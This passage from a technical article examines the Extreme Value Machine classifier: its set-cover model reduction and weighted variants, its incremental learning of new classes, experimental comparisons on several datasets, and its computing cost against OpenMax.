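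For a class with N training points, let a_ij be 1 if x_i covers x_j and 0 otherwise, and let I_i be 1 if the model keeps x_i. The smallest adequate model solves an integer programme:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij} I_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad I_i \in \{0,1\}$$

The constraint requires that at least one kept point covers each training point. A solution always exists because every point covers itself.

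With k = 1, every training point still gets a probability of at least ς from its own class, so the classifier rejects none of them if δ is no higher than ς, but it may mislabel some. Suppose the reduction drops a point near the edge of class A that another A point covers with probability 0.52. Before the reduction, the point's own anchor gave it a probability of 1. If an anchor of class B gives it 0.57, the same probability that the ten-point fit gave its nearest other-class point, the classifier now assigns it to B.

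### The greedy cover

This is the Set Cover problem. Its input is a universe of elements and a collection of subsets, and the task is to find the fewest subsets that together contain every element. Here the universe is the class's training points, and each point contributes one subset, the points it covers. Set Cover is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time. Rudd and colleagues use a greedy approximation and run it on each class separately:

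1. Compute the distances between all points of the class.
2. For each point, list the points that it covers.
3. Keep the point that covers the most points not yet covered.
4. Mark those points as covered.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every point is covered.

For example, a class might have points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 on a line. The point at 2 has a coverage radius of 2.2, and the others each have a radius of 1.

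| Point | Coverage radius | Points it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3, 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

The greedy algorithm first keeps the point at 2, which covers five of the six points. It then keeps the point at 9, which no other point covers. The model therefore retains two of six points, a vector ratio of one third. No single point covers all six, so two is the minimum.

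The greedy algorithm can select more extreme vectors than necessary. For example, suppose a class has points at 0, 1.5, 3, 4, 5.5 and 7, with coverage radii of 1.5 for the points at 1.5 and 5.5, 2.5 for the point at 3, and 1 for the rest. The points at 1.5 and 5.5 cover three points each and together cover the whole class. But the greedy algorithm starts with the point at 3, which covers four, and then needs two more points to cover 0 and 7, so it selects three extreme vectors instead of two.

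A short argument limits how bad this can get. Suppose the best cover uses m points. Whatever the greedy algorithm has done so far, those m points together cover all u points that are still uncovered, so at least one of them covers u/m or more. The next greedy step therefore removes at least a fraction 1/m of what is left, and after t steps the number of uncovered points is at most

$$N\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{t} < N e^{-t/m}$$

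Once t reaches m ln N, this is below 1, so every point is covered. The greedy cover is therefore at most 1 + ln N times as large as the smallest possible cover. For a class of 1,300 points, this factor is 8.2.

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor for Set Cover in general, unless P = NP. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (Melder, 2021) traces two decades of proofs that raised the limit from a quarter of log n in 1994 to ln n. The last proof, in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013), showed that approximating Set Cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n is NP-hard for every ε > 0.

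These results concern the worst case over arbitrary collections of subsets, whereas each of the EVM's subsets consists of the points inside a ball centred on a training point. On a line, this restriction makes an exact solution easy to compute. In a plane, the problem is NP-complete even if all the discs have the same size. In thousands of dimensions, balls can produce almost any pattern of coverage, so the restriction probably helps little with deep features.

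### Outliers

Rudd and colleagues argue that the cover step also deals with outliers. An outlier usually lies near a point of another class and covers few points, so the greedy algorithm adds it "very late, if at all".

In the six-point example, the point at 9 is selected last, which fits "very late" but not "if at all". It has to be selected because every point must be covered and no other point can cover it. A nearby point of another class would not help, since only points of the same class count as cover. Being selected late also has no effect if the algorithm runs to the end, because the classifier takes the largest Ψ over all extreme vectors, regardless of order. A mislabelled point deep inside another class therefore still causes wrong answers in a small region around it.

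The greedy algorithm can even select an outlier first if the outlier lies on the side of its class away from the other classes. Suppose a class has fifty points packed closely around 0 and one stray point at +4, with the other classes again at −4 to −8. The points around 0 cover one another but not the stray point. The stray point has a coverage radius of 5.1 and covers all of them, so the algorithm selects it first and stops, leaving it as the only extreme vector of the class.

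### A fixed number of extreme vectors

With a fixed ς, the size of the model depends on the data. For devices with limited memory, Rudd and colleagues give a second algorithm that takes a maximum number of extreme vectors per class and searches for a suitable ς by bisection. It starts with ς halfway between 0 and 1 and runs the greedy cover. If the cover is too large, the algorithm lowers ς, which enlarges every coverage radius. If the cover is too small, it raises ς. The search ends when the cover has the requested size or ς nearly stops changing. If there are still too many extreme vectors, the algorithm keeps the ones that the greedy cover chose first.

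This last cut can remove an isolated outlier. Suppose the user allows one extreme vector for the six-point class, the radii in the table hold at ς = 0.5, and every curve has κ = 5. The point at 2 would cover the point at 9 only if its radius grew from 2.2 to 7, which requires lowering ς to about 10⁻⁹⁸. The bisection stops long before ς gets that low, leaving two extreme vectors, and the cut then drops the point at 9 because it was selected second. After the cut, training points are no longer guaranteed to be covered. The cut also would not remove the stray at +4, which was selected first.

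Rudd and colleagues also suggest limiting the size of the whole model rather than of each class, or running the reduction only when the model exceeds its limit.

### How much the models shrink

Rudd and colleagues tested the fixed-size version on the Letter dataset, this time with all 26 letters known. The table's last column gives the coverage radius that the same ς would produce in the example with other-class points at distances 4 to 8.

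| Training points kept | ς | Accuracy | Coverage radius in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 96% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.492 | about the same | 3.06 |
| 40% | 0.186 | about the same | 3.65 |
| 10% | 0.008 | 92% | 4.53 |

They conclude that ς can vary widely with little effect on accuracy. This is probably because the curves are steep, so even a 60-fold reduction in ς increases the radius by only about 50% (last column).

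The error rate doubles from 4% to 8% at the smallest size. The test also does not measure rejection, because it has no unknown letters. In the open-set version of the letters test, the rejection threshold δ reached 0.07. With ς at 0.008, a training point can count as covered at a probability of 0.01, which is below that threshold, so the classifier would reject it as unknown.

In that open-set test, with ς at 0.5, Rudd and colleagues report that the EVM's vector ratio was an order of magnitude smaller than those of the W-SVM and an ordinary SVM, which were both above 1. An SVM can retain more vectors than it had training points because it needs separate machines for different classes, and a point is counted again for each machine in which it is a support vector. Storing each repeated point only once would shrink the ordinary SVM considerably. It would help the W-SVM less, because its machines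 use different kernels and must repeat the calculation for each.

On ImageNet, also with ς = 0.5, the classes arrived in four batches of 50:

| Classes so far | Extreme vectors | Training points so far | Vector ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16,309 | 64,817 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 35,213 | 129,395 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 52,489 | 194,217 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 74,845 | 255,224 | 0.29 |

The reduction saves about three quarters of the storage, but the model still grows slightly faster than the data, from 326 extreme vectors per class to 374. One likely reason is that new classes fill the space between the old ones, so margins shrink and each point covers fewer others. But the increase is uneven. The extreme vectors added with the last batch amount to 37% of its training points, compared with 27% for the batch before, so some classes may be more scattered than others.

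Rudd and colleagues give no ImageNet accuracy for an unreduced model, so the effect of this reduction on accuracy is unknown. The table also doesn't show how close the greedy algorithm came to the smallest cover. The logarithmic bound alone would allow the smallest cover to have only about 40 extreme vectors per class in the first batch.

The vector ratio depends on the tail size as well as on ς, because a larger tail widens the curves and wider curves cover more points. In the example, doubling τ from 5 to 10 raises the coverage radius at ς = 0.5 from 3.04 to 4.26. The ImageNet ratios come from a model with a tail of 33,998 points, and a smaller tail would have left more extreme vectors.

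Some applications gain little from the reduction. Günther and colleagues, who had at most three photographs of each person, skipped it and kept every anchor. The package on PyPI also skips it by default, though its sample code sets a coverage threshold of 0.7.

*Towards Efficient Incremental Extreme Value Theory Algorithms for Open World Recognition*, a master's thesis outline from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, warns that the reduction can also unbalance the classes and in the extreme case nearly remove some of them. A compact class may shrink to one extreme vector while a scattered one keeps hundreds. This does little harm when the classifier uses only the largest value of Ψ (k = 1), since the one vector still covers the whole class. It matters more when the classifier averages the k largest values, as Rudd and colleagues did. In the six-point class with κ = 5 and k = 2, an input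 at 3 scores 0.99 with all anchors kept but 0.49 after the reduction, because the second-best anchor is then the one at 9.

### Clustering before the fit

The clustering-enabled EVM, or C-EVM, shrinks the data before fitting any curves. James Henrydoss developed it to detect network intrusions during his doctorate under Boult, and published it with Boult and others in 2020. According to Koch and colleagues, it runs the DBSCAN clustering algorithm on each class. DBSCAN joins points into a cluster if they lie in a continuous dense region, so the number of clusters depends on the data. The C-EVM then takes the average, or centroid, of each cluster and fits an ordinary EVM to the centroids.

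This changes the edges of a class in two ways. A centroid lies inside its cluster, so points at the rim lose their own anchors, and no constraint ensures that the centroid's curve covers them. But the other classes are also reduced to centroids, which widens the margins and lets each class extend farther into the gap between classes. Suppose one class spreads evenly from −1 to 1 and another from 3 to 5. For an anchor at 0, the smallest margin distance is 1.5 when all the other class's points are present, and 2 when only its centroid at 4 remains. According to Koch and colleagues, outliers also have a strong influence because they pull the centroids towards them.

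The C-EVM offers no control over the size of the model and may barely reduce it. When Koch and colleagues ran it on features of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the settings from the C-EVM paper, DBSCAN removed only about 3% of the points on average. The final model had 2,294 extreme vectors for 50 known classes. Those settings may just have suited this feature space badly, since whether DBSCAN counts a region as dense depends on a distance the user chooses.

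### A weighted cover with a budget

Koch and colleagues replace the cover step itself. Their weighted maximum K-set cover starts from a budget of K extreme vectors per class and asks which K points cover the class best. It has no coverage threshold. In the original reduction, inclusion probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same at ς = 0.5, and 0.49 counts for nothing. Here each probability counts at its own value:

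$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} \beta_{ij}\,\Psi(x_i,x_j) + \beta_{ji}\,\Psi(x_j,x_i)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i \le K, \qquad \beta_{ij}+\beta_{ji}\le 1$$

All the β and γ are 0 or 1. The model keeps x_i if γ_i = 1, and β_ij = 1 means that a kept x_i is counted as covering x_j. Under the second constraint, if the model keeps two points that cover each other, only one of them is counted as covering the other. Koch and colleagues added this constraint because points near the centre of a class tend to cover one another, and without it the selection would favour them too much.

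The greedy procedure has four steps:

1. For each point, add up the inclusion probabilities that it gives to the other points of its class.
2. Keep the point with the largest sum.
3. From every other point's sum, subtract the probability that this point gives to the one just kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K extreme vectors.

It runs faster than the fixed-size set cover because it needs no bisection. The sums for the six-point class with κ = 5 and K = 2 are as follows.

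| Point | Sum at the start | Sum after keeping the point at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.27 | kept |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty halves the sums of the two points next to the one at 2, which leaves four points, not including the one at 9, nearly tied for second place. Set cover would keep the point at 9 as the second extreme vector, but the weighted version picks a point that the first extreme vector already covers. The reduced model then gives an input at 9 a probability of almost zero and rejects it, even though there is a training point at 9.

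The weighted version concentrates its selection where the class is dense, and the edges of the class's region shrink towards the centre, because the objective has no term for leaving a point uncovered and several extreme vectors can get credit for covering the same point. Koch and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In their two-dimensional illustration with three classes, set cover limited to ten extreme vectors per class produced scattered boundaries and was sensitive to outliers, whereas the weighted version ignored the outliers and left more space open.

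However, the procedure cannot distinguish an outlier from a rare variety of the class. Suppose a class has 100 examples of one variety and 10 of another, and every example covers its own variety almost perfectly and the other not at all. The sums start at 99 for the common variety and 9 for the rare one. Each choice from the common variety lowers the sums there by only 1, so the procedure keeps 90 common examples before the first rare one, whereas set cover would keep one of each.

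How often this matters depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, with ten extreme vectors per class, the weighted cover recognised known classes more accurately than set cover. Koch and colleagues also fed centroids from the C-EVM into their weighted cover. This combination keeps the C-EVM's model at a fixed size but is more sensitive to outliers than the weighted cover alone.

### Errors on other classes

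Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that their cover step has no parameter for trading errors on the positive class against errors on the negatives. The integer programme counts only how many points of its own class an anchor covers. It does not penalise an anchor whose curve extends over another class, and since wide curves cover more points, the greedy algorithm tends to select them.

They suggest adding weights to the cover problem. One way would be to give each anchor a weight of 1 plus a penalty c for every other-class point it covers, and to keep the anchor with the lowest weight per newly covered point. Suppose three points of another class lie about two units above the point at 2 in the six-point example, within its coverage radius but outside that of every other point. With c = 1, the point at 2 has a weight of 4 and covers five points, or 0.8 per point. The points at 1 and 3 each have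 a weight of 1 and cover three points, or 0.33 per point. The greedy algorithm would keep the point at 1, then the one at 3 or 4, and finally the one at 9. The vector ratio would rise from one third to one half, and no extreme vector would cover a point of the other class.

Neither later variant adds such a weight. The C-EVM clusters each class separately, and the weighted K-set cover's objective sums probabilities only between points of the same class.

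## Adding new classes to a trained model

In open-world recognition, people label the inputs an EVM has rejected, and the EVM has to learn from them. By then it has discarded most of its earlier training data, so each update starts from the extreme vectors kept in the last reduction.

### One update

Rudd and colleagues update the model in batches. A batch can contain new classes, new examples of old classes, or both. An update has four steps:

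1. Fit a curve to every point in the batch. The other-class points for this fit are the stored extreme vectors of other classes and the batch's own points from other classes.
2. Refit the curve of each stored extreme vector that now has a new point among its τ nearest other-class points.
3. For each class that received data, run the set cover on its old extreme vectors and its new points together.
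4. Keep the points that the cover selects and discard the rest.

Rudd and colleagues note that new classes can affect earlier models, but they do not explain how to refit the stored curves. Koch and colleagues later supplied a rule for which curves need a refit. The set cover does not favor old extreme vectors, so a new point that covers more of the class can replace one of them.

### Why a new class changes the old ones

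The earlier example had an anchor, here assigned to class A, whose five nearest other-class points lie at distances 14 to 18. With δ = 0.05, this anchor accepts inputs up to a distance of 9.1. If a new class D appears with five points at distances 4 to 8 from the anchor, the old curve gives each of them a probability of at least 0.55, so the EVM labels them all as A until the update.

In the update, with τ = 5, the points of D replace all the old points in the tail of A's anchor, and the acceptance radius falls from 9.1 to 4.1. Adding curves for D without refitting A's curve would not be enough. D's anchors would give higher values close to D's points, but A's anchor would still accept inputs up to 9.1 away in every other direction.

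The example also shows why Rudd and colleagues prefer batches to single points. If only the D point at distance 4 had arrived, the anchor's margins would be 2, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The fit would give κ = 3.5 and λ = 7.3, and the acceptance radius would rise to 10.0 instead of falling. A single point from a new class affects the fit like a mislabelled point, and the curve moves to the right place only when more of the class arrives.

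Koch and colleagues call this influence of one class on another "implicit concept drift". Their example is leopards and jaguars, which may share parts of the feature space, so that learning one changes what the model should accept as the other. In direct concept drift, the class itself changes, as a person's face does with age.

### What the reduction loses

Without reduction, the order in which classes are added does not affect the final model, because every anchor ends up with the same τ nearest points from other classes. Reduction can make the final model depend heavily on that order.

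Suppose class A has three points, at (0, 0), (0, 6) and (0, −6), and class B has five, at (14, 0), (15, 0) and so on up to (18, 0). With τ = 5 and ς = 0.5, the point at the origin covers every point of its class within a distance of 8.1, so the reduction keeps it and discards the other two. Adding a new class D, with points at (4, 0) to (8, 0), shrinks the curve at the origin. The probability this curve gives to an input at (0, 6), where A had a training point before the reduction, drops from 0.985 to practically zero, and the EVM no longer recognises that input as A.

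If D had been added before B, the origin would have covered only points within 3.0 of it, and all three points of A would have kept their own anchors. Adding B later would not have affected A, because B is farther from A's points than D is. The same data added in a different order would therefore have produced a model that recognises all three points of A.

The discarded points are also unavailable as negatives for classes added later. In the ImageNet experiment of Rudd and colleagues, the model held 16,309 extreme vectors when the second batch of 50 classes arrived with 64,578 training points. The old classes made up half of the training data so far but supplied only about a fifth of the points for the new fits. An EVM could store the τ tail distances of each extreme vector to preserve the effect of discarded points on existing curves, but this would not help classes added later.

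Rudd and colleagues do not compare their updated model with one trained on all 200 classes at once, so it is unclear how much the updates reduce accuracy.

### Refitting only the affected curves

If a batch is small, most stored curves don't change, because no new point is close enough to enter their tails. Koch and colleagues therefore refit a curve only if a new point from another class is closer than the farthest point in the curve's tail. They store that largest tail distance with each extreme vector, so the update only has to compare it with the distances to the new points.

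If the tail lies at distances 4 to 8, the stored value is 8. A new point at distance 9 falls outside the tail, so a refit would return the same κ and λ. A new point at 7.5 replaces the one at 8, so the curve needs a refit and the stored value falls to 7.5. Partial fitting therefore matches full retraining exactly, unless the EVM has discarded points, which only full retraining can bring back.

Using a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Koch and colleagues kept every training point and measured how many extreme vectors needed a refit. The table gives the percentage for each update.

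| Tail size τ | Batch of 5 | Batch of 25 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.68 | 5.15 | 9.63 | 21.19 |
| 25 | 2.44 | 10.81 | 19.26 | 32.54 | 58.05 |
| 100 | 8.93 | 33.29 | 51.55 | 72.22 | 93.04 |
| 250 | 20.17 | 59.83 | 79.40 | 93.42 | 99.51 |

The percentage of extreme vectors affected depends mostly on the product of batch size and tail size τ. A batch of 25 with a tail of 100 affects 33.29% of them, and a batch of 100 with a tail of 25 affects 32.54%. If an extreme vector already has n other-class points and the new points come from the same distribution, each new point enters its tail with a probability of roughly τ/n, so a larger batch or a larger tail makes a change more likely.

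Smaller batches reduce the computation for each update, but not for the whole sequence. With τ = 250, adding 250 points in one batch causes at most one refit per extreme vector. Adding them in 50 batches of 5 causes about ten, since each batch affects 20.17% of the extreme vectors. The method also saves almost no computation when the tail is a large part of the data. With the ImageNet tail of 33,998 points and batches of about 60,000, practically every curve would need a refit after each batch.

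### The open-world test on ImageNet

The main test of the EVM's updates is the ImageNet experiment that Rudd and colleagues published with the method. They took the procedure from Bendale and Boult, who had designed it for Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), which stores one mean per class. Rudd and colleagues described the images with AlexNet features instead of the counts of hand-designed local patterns that Bendale and Boult had used.

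Rudd and colleagues first trained the classifier on 50 classes. They then ran five tests, using images from the known classes and from 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 unknown classes. They added 50 classes at a time, repeating the tests after each addition, until the classifier had been trained on 200. They chose the settings of both methods by cross-class validation on the first 50 classes and kept them for all later steps.

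They also tried a third method, an incremental classifier based on kernel density estimation, which models each class by adding up small bumps centered on its examples. They dropped it because it had learned fewer than 40 examples after 24 hours, and at that rate the whole benchmark would have taken about 18 years.

The EVM had higher accuracy and F1 scores than NNO at every point, and Rudd and colleagues call the difference dramatic. The gap widened as the number of known or unknown classes grew. They plot the results as surfaces and give no numbers, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

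They also observe that the EVM's accuracy rose as classes were added, and attribute this to its ability to reject inputs. Accuracy in this test counts a rejected unknown as a correct answer, so it can rise without any improvement on the known classes. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of known images correctly and rejects 95% of unknown ones. Its accuracy on 50 known classes alone is 60%. Adding 200 unknown classes of the same size to the test raises its accuracy to 88%, and a classifier that rejected everything would reach 80%. Bendale and Boult had warned about this problem and tuned NNO on the F1 score instead. The EVM's lead in F1 is therefore better evidence than its rise in accuracy.

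The comparison is more informative about NNO than about the Weibull curves. By the end, NNO described 200 classes with 200 means, while the EVM had 74,845 extreme vectors. Cosine distance suited the EVM, but NNO rejected nearly all test images with it, so Rudd and colleagues ran NNO with Euclidean distance. A fairer comparison would have been with a nearest-neighbour classifier with a rejection threshold, which, like the EVM, stores many points per class and learns new classes without retraining. Rudd and colleagues included such a classifier in the letters test but not in this one.

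### Photographs, faces and handwriting

Koch and colleagues compared the EVM with nearest-neighbour classifiers on three smaller datasets. They objected that a large first training phase is unrealistic because nobody knows the cameras and lighting of a new application in advance. Their test on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, therefore starts with only two known classes.

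The experiment treats 50 randomly chosen classes as known and the other 50 as unknown. Each batch of 24 images adds one new class and more examples of the earlier ones, until all 50 known classes are in the model. Training then continues on the same classes up to the 100th batch. The test set stays the same throughout, so each class counts as unknown until it is added to the model. As classes are added, the openness of the problem falls from 80.2% to 18.4%.

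They measure the share of known inputs that a classifier accepts and labels correctly at a fixed false alarm rate, which is the share of unknown inputs it accepts. They set the acceptance threshold on the test data, which a real user could not do, but all methods had the same advantage.

All versions of the EVM began at about 95% with a false alarm rate of 10%, and they stayed close together for the first 250 images. Later, the versions with the weighted cover, which kept ten extreme vectors per class, clearly did better than the others at false alarm rates of 10% and 1%, but the methods did not clearly differ at 0.1%. The weighted versions also began to recover once new classes stopped arriving, whereas the original set cover with the same budget kept getting worse. Koch and colleagues put the overall gain at about 12%.

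With the weighted cover, a budget of 50 extreme vectors per class sometimes did worse than a budget of 10. Koch and colleagues suggest that a model with more stored data adapts less easily. But the experiment used only 2,400 training images, or about 48 per known class, so the model with a budget of 50 kept almost all of its data. A simpler explanation is that, with a budget of 10, the weighted cover drops the points at the edges of a class, and the curves around those points had accepted unknown images.

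The other two datasets have few examples per class, and each of their batches contains only new classes. For faces, Koch and colleagues used about 2,900 photographs of 1,680 people, in ten batches of 168 people. For handwriting, they used five historical pages from each of 720 writers. They treated 216 writers as unknown and added the other 504 in nine batches, using four pages per writer for training and one for testing. The table shows how the weighted cover affected accuracy on each dataset.

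| Data | Training examples per class | Kept per class | Effect of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 48 | 10 | better, except at the lowest false alarm rate |
| Faces | 1 or 3 | 1 | about the same |
| Handwriting | 4 | 1 | no improvement |

The reduction helped only where a class had dozens of examples to choose from. When each writer has four pages, a single page is a poor summary, and Koch and colleagues note that the result depends heavily on how the class is distributed. They report that the model became four times simpler on faces, but keeping one photograph per person reduces the stored points only from 2,900 to 1,680, a factor of 1.7, because most people had only one photograph to begin with.

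The strongest competing method was a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares an input's similarity to the two most similar classes and rejects the input if the two similarities are too close. It was weak on CIFAR-100. On faces it matched the clustering-enabled EVM, except at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, where it did worse. On handwriting it beat the conventional EVM and did about as well as the best variant, which clustered the data and kept all the resulting points. So the Weibull curves are not always worth fitting when each class has only a few examples.

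The effect of tail size also varied by dataset. It was almost zero on CIFAR-100. On handwriting, tails of 5 or 10 did better than larger ones at a false alarm rate of 10%, but the advantage shrank at stricter thresholds. Koch and colleagues conclude that steep curves, with more open space between writers, suit the handwriting data.

### Network intrusions

Intrusion detection is a natural use for a classifier that can be extended, because new kinds of attack appear all the time. Henrydoss, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Incremental Open Set Intrusion Recognition Using Extreme Value Machine*, tested the EVM on KDDCUP'99, a set of network connection records. They found that its performance "mirrors" that of the W-SVM, and note that the EVM can also learn incrementally.

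This is evidence that the EVM recognises known and unknown attacks about as well as the W-SVM. The comparison does not measure the quality of the EVM's updates, because the W-SVM has no updates to compare them with. Similar performance is also easy to reach on this dataset. When Cruz and colleagues tested the W-SVM on such records, unknown attacks were so rare that even an SVM with sigmoid probabilities matched its overall performance.

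### Features that stay fixed

An update changes the EVM's curves but not the neural network that computes the features. If the network gives a new class the same features as an old one, no curve can separate them. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) state that fixed features work only if they already contain the information needed for future classes. They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no later step can restore information the features have lost.

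Bendale and Boult had already seen a related effect with NNO, which learns a linear map at the start and doesn't update it. Both NNO and the plain nearest-class-mean classifier did better when the map was learned from 200 classes than from 50.

More recent results show how much the rejection of unknown images can depend on the network that supplies the features. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, tested several rejection methods using fixed features and a set of small photographs in ten classes. One method scored each image by its average distance to the five nearest training points. This score had an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing, with features from ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. It reached 0.88 with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. An EVM's results on one network's features may therefore be a poor guide to its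 results on another's.

Such tests also have the difficulty that the network can already have been trained on classes that are unknown to the classifier. The standard AlexNet was trained to distinguish all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition. If Rudd and colleagues used it unchanged, its features had already been trained to separate the classes that the EVM was to treat as unknown. Koch and colleagues likewise adjusted their network on CIFAR-100 images before the first class arrived. A class that is also new to the network could be much harder to reject and to learn.

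One remedy is to update the network too. *Self-Supervised Features Improve Open-World Learning* (2021) starts from features learned without labels and adapts them to the new classes in each phase. It avoids labels at the start because features learned from a few known classes tend to mix unknown classes with known ones. *Evolving from Unknown to Known* (2025) also approaches the problem through representation learning. Updating the network does not combine easily with an EVM, because the EVM's extreme vectors are outputs of the old network and their distances are not meaningful in the new feature space. The user would have to keep the original images, recompute their features and refit every curve.

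### Who labels the rejected inputs

Bendale and Boult assume that the people who label new data make no mistakes, so the classifier's mistakes only add to the labellers' workload. They warn that errors would compound if the system learned from its own answers instead.

The ImageNet test also assumes that every unknown input is labeled, including those the classifier failed to detect. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, object that this assumption made performance in the earlier tests look unrealistically good. The criticism carries some weight because it comes from Boult's own laboratory. In the example above, the EVM accepts all five points of class D as A, so a person who looks only at rejected inputs would never see them, and the update that corrects A's curve would never happen.

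Jafarzadeh and colleagues extended the EVM to add classes without human input. Their version stores the features of rejected inputs in a buffer. When the buffer is large enough, a clustering algorithm groups the features, and a small classifier uses the spread of each group to determine whether the group is good enough to be a class. The EVM learns the groups that pass, and the rest stay in the buffer until more data arrive. In ImageNet-scale tests, systems with this quality check did significantly better than simple combinations that learned from detected inputs immediately. The features remain fixed, and the new classes have no names.

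A compromise is to label only some of the new examples. Prijatelj and colleagues' test procedure for videos of human activities supplies labels for none, half or all of them. The classifier has to rank the examples by how useful a label would be, and the EVM has no built-in rule for doing this.

*OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) also automates the naming of new text classes. It clusters the rejected texts and labels each cluster with keywords extracted from it. Its highest average accuracy over four rounds of learning was 82.54%, and its lowest accuracy was 65.87%.

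### Stored examples

An EVM must keep feature vectors from every class it has learned, both as anchors and as negatives for later fits. Neural networks that learn classes one after another store what they learn in their weights. Training on new classes overwrites those weights, and accuracy on the old classes can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To counter this, Parmar and Thakur keep old examples, as an EVM does, and add a penalty when the network's outputs for old classes drift.

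Another option is to store one summary per class. Bhatti and colleagues compared three methods that do this with prototypes. Each method learned seven classes in full and then three more from at most ten images each, with the network's convolutional layers frozen after the first stage. The best method reached 84.7% with ten images per new class, and none of the three gained much beyond five images. These tests did not include unknown classes, which the study examined separately.

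The EVM rarely appears in this recent work. *On the Learning with Augmented Class via Forests* (2025) cites it, but Bhatti and colleagues leave it out of their comparison, and OpenCML uses a neural network's own outputs to reject unknown texts. Bisgin and colleagues tested the EVM in 2024, but as an open-set classifier rather than one that learns new classes.

Weibull fits are still in use. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) fits one curve per class to the largest distances from the class mean, much as OpenMax does. With fixed features, adding a class to such a model requires only one new mean and one new curve. The drawback is that the old curves stay the same even when the new class lies right next to an old one.

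## Computing cost as data and classes grow

OpenMax fits one Weibull curve per class, while the EVM fits one per training point. On the standard ImageNet training set, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes (about 1,280 per class), OpenMax would fit 1,000 curves and the EVM about 1.28 million. The table assumes 2,048 features per image, the number ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, computes before its class scores.

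| Cost | How it grows for the EVM | EVM | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances for the fits | square of all the data | 1.64 trillion | 1.28 million |
| Weibull fits | number of training points | 1.28 million | 1,000 |
| Distances for the reduction | square of each class | 1.64 billion | none |
| Stored vectors | number of points kept | 1.28 million, or 371,000 after reduction to 29% | 1,000 |
| Storage at 4 bytes per number | the same | 10.5 GB, or 3.0 GB | 8.2 MB |
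| Distances per query | the same | 1.28 million, or 371,000 | at most 1,000 |

### Training

The ImageNet training set contains about 818 billion pairs of points from different classes. Rudd and colleagues' published pseudocode handles one class at a time and computes the distance for each pair twice, which gives the 1.64 trillion in the table. Each distance takes roughly 4,100 arithmetic operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains ten trillion operations per second would need about 11 minutes to compute all 1.64 trillion distances, which is manageable. With ten times the data, it would need 19 hours.

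Storing all these distances at once would take 6.5 TB. Processing one class at a time takes only 6.5 GB, because the program can discard each class's distances after fitting that class.

The next step is to find each anchor's tail. Rudd and colleagues sort the distances, which takes time proportional to N log N per anchor for N training points, or about 33 trillion comparisons for all anchors. A full sort is unnecessary because the likelihood equations contain only sums over the tail, so the order of the margins does not matter. A selection algorithm can find the τ smallest distances for each anchor in time proportional to N.

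Rudd and colleagues say each Weibull fit takes constant time because they cap the number of iterations. As the data grow, this holds only if τ stays fixed, since each iteration sums one term for each of τ margins. With τ = 75, one iteration for all 1.28 million anchors covers 96 million margins. If τ instead kept the same ratio to features and classes that they found on ImageNet, it would be about 340,000 here, and one iteration would cover 435 billion margins.

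The reduction compares points only within a class, so it needs a thousandth as many distances as the fits, though this fraction depends on how the data divide into classes. With the same 1.28 million images in ten classes, the reduction would need 164 billion distances, a hundred times as many as it does now. If the data grow because new classes arrive, the reduction's total computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, while the computation of distances between classes grows with the square of that number.

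Tuning can take more computation than training. For their ImageNet experiment, Rudd and colleagues ran 50 rounds of three-fold cross-validation, training 150 models, each on two thirds of the first batch. If the program recomputed the distances for each model, tuning required about twelve times as many distances as the final training on all four batches. Bisgin and colleagues tried 80 combinations of tail size and distance multiplier on each of nine networks.

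Most of this repetition is avoidable. The PyPI package accepts a precomputed distance matrix, so the same matrix can be used for every tail size. Changing the distance multiplier doesn't require a new fit, because it only rescales λ and leaves κ unchanged. The 80 combinations therefore need only ten sets of fits.

### Memory and queries

The Weibull parameters, two per anchor, take up 10 MB in the unreduced model, compared with 10.5 GB for the feature vectors. The 29% in the table is the vector ratio that Rudd and colleagues reached with 200 classes. That ratio was still rising, so 3.0 GB may be too low for 1,000 classes. The reduction comes after the fits, so it does not lower the memory needed to train on all the data at once.

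Classifying a query requires computing its distance to every stored vector, which takes 2.6 billion multiplications for the unreduced model. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion to compute the features of one image, so the EVM would add about two thirds to the computation needed to recognise it. After reduction, the EVM would add about a fifth. OpenMax adds almost nothing, and even less if it measures distances only to the few classes with the highest scores.

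The extra computation is harder to accept because, according to *COSTARR* (2025), neither method was much more accurate in experiments than a good ordinary classifier.

### Measured times

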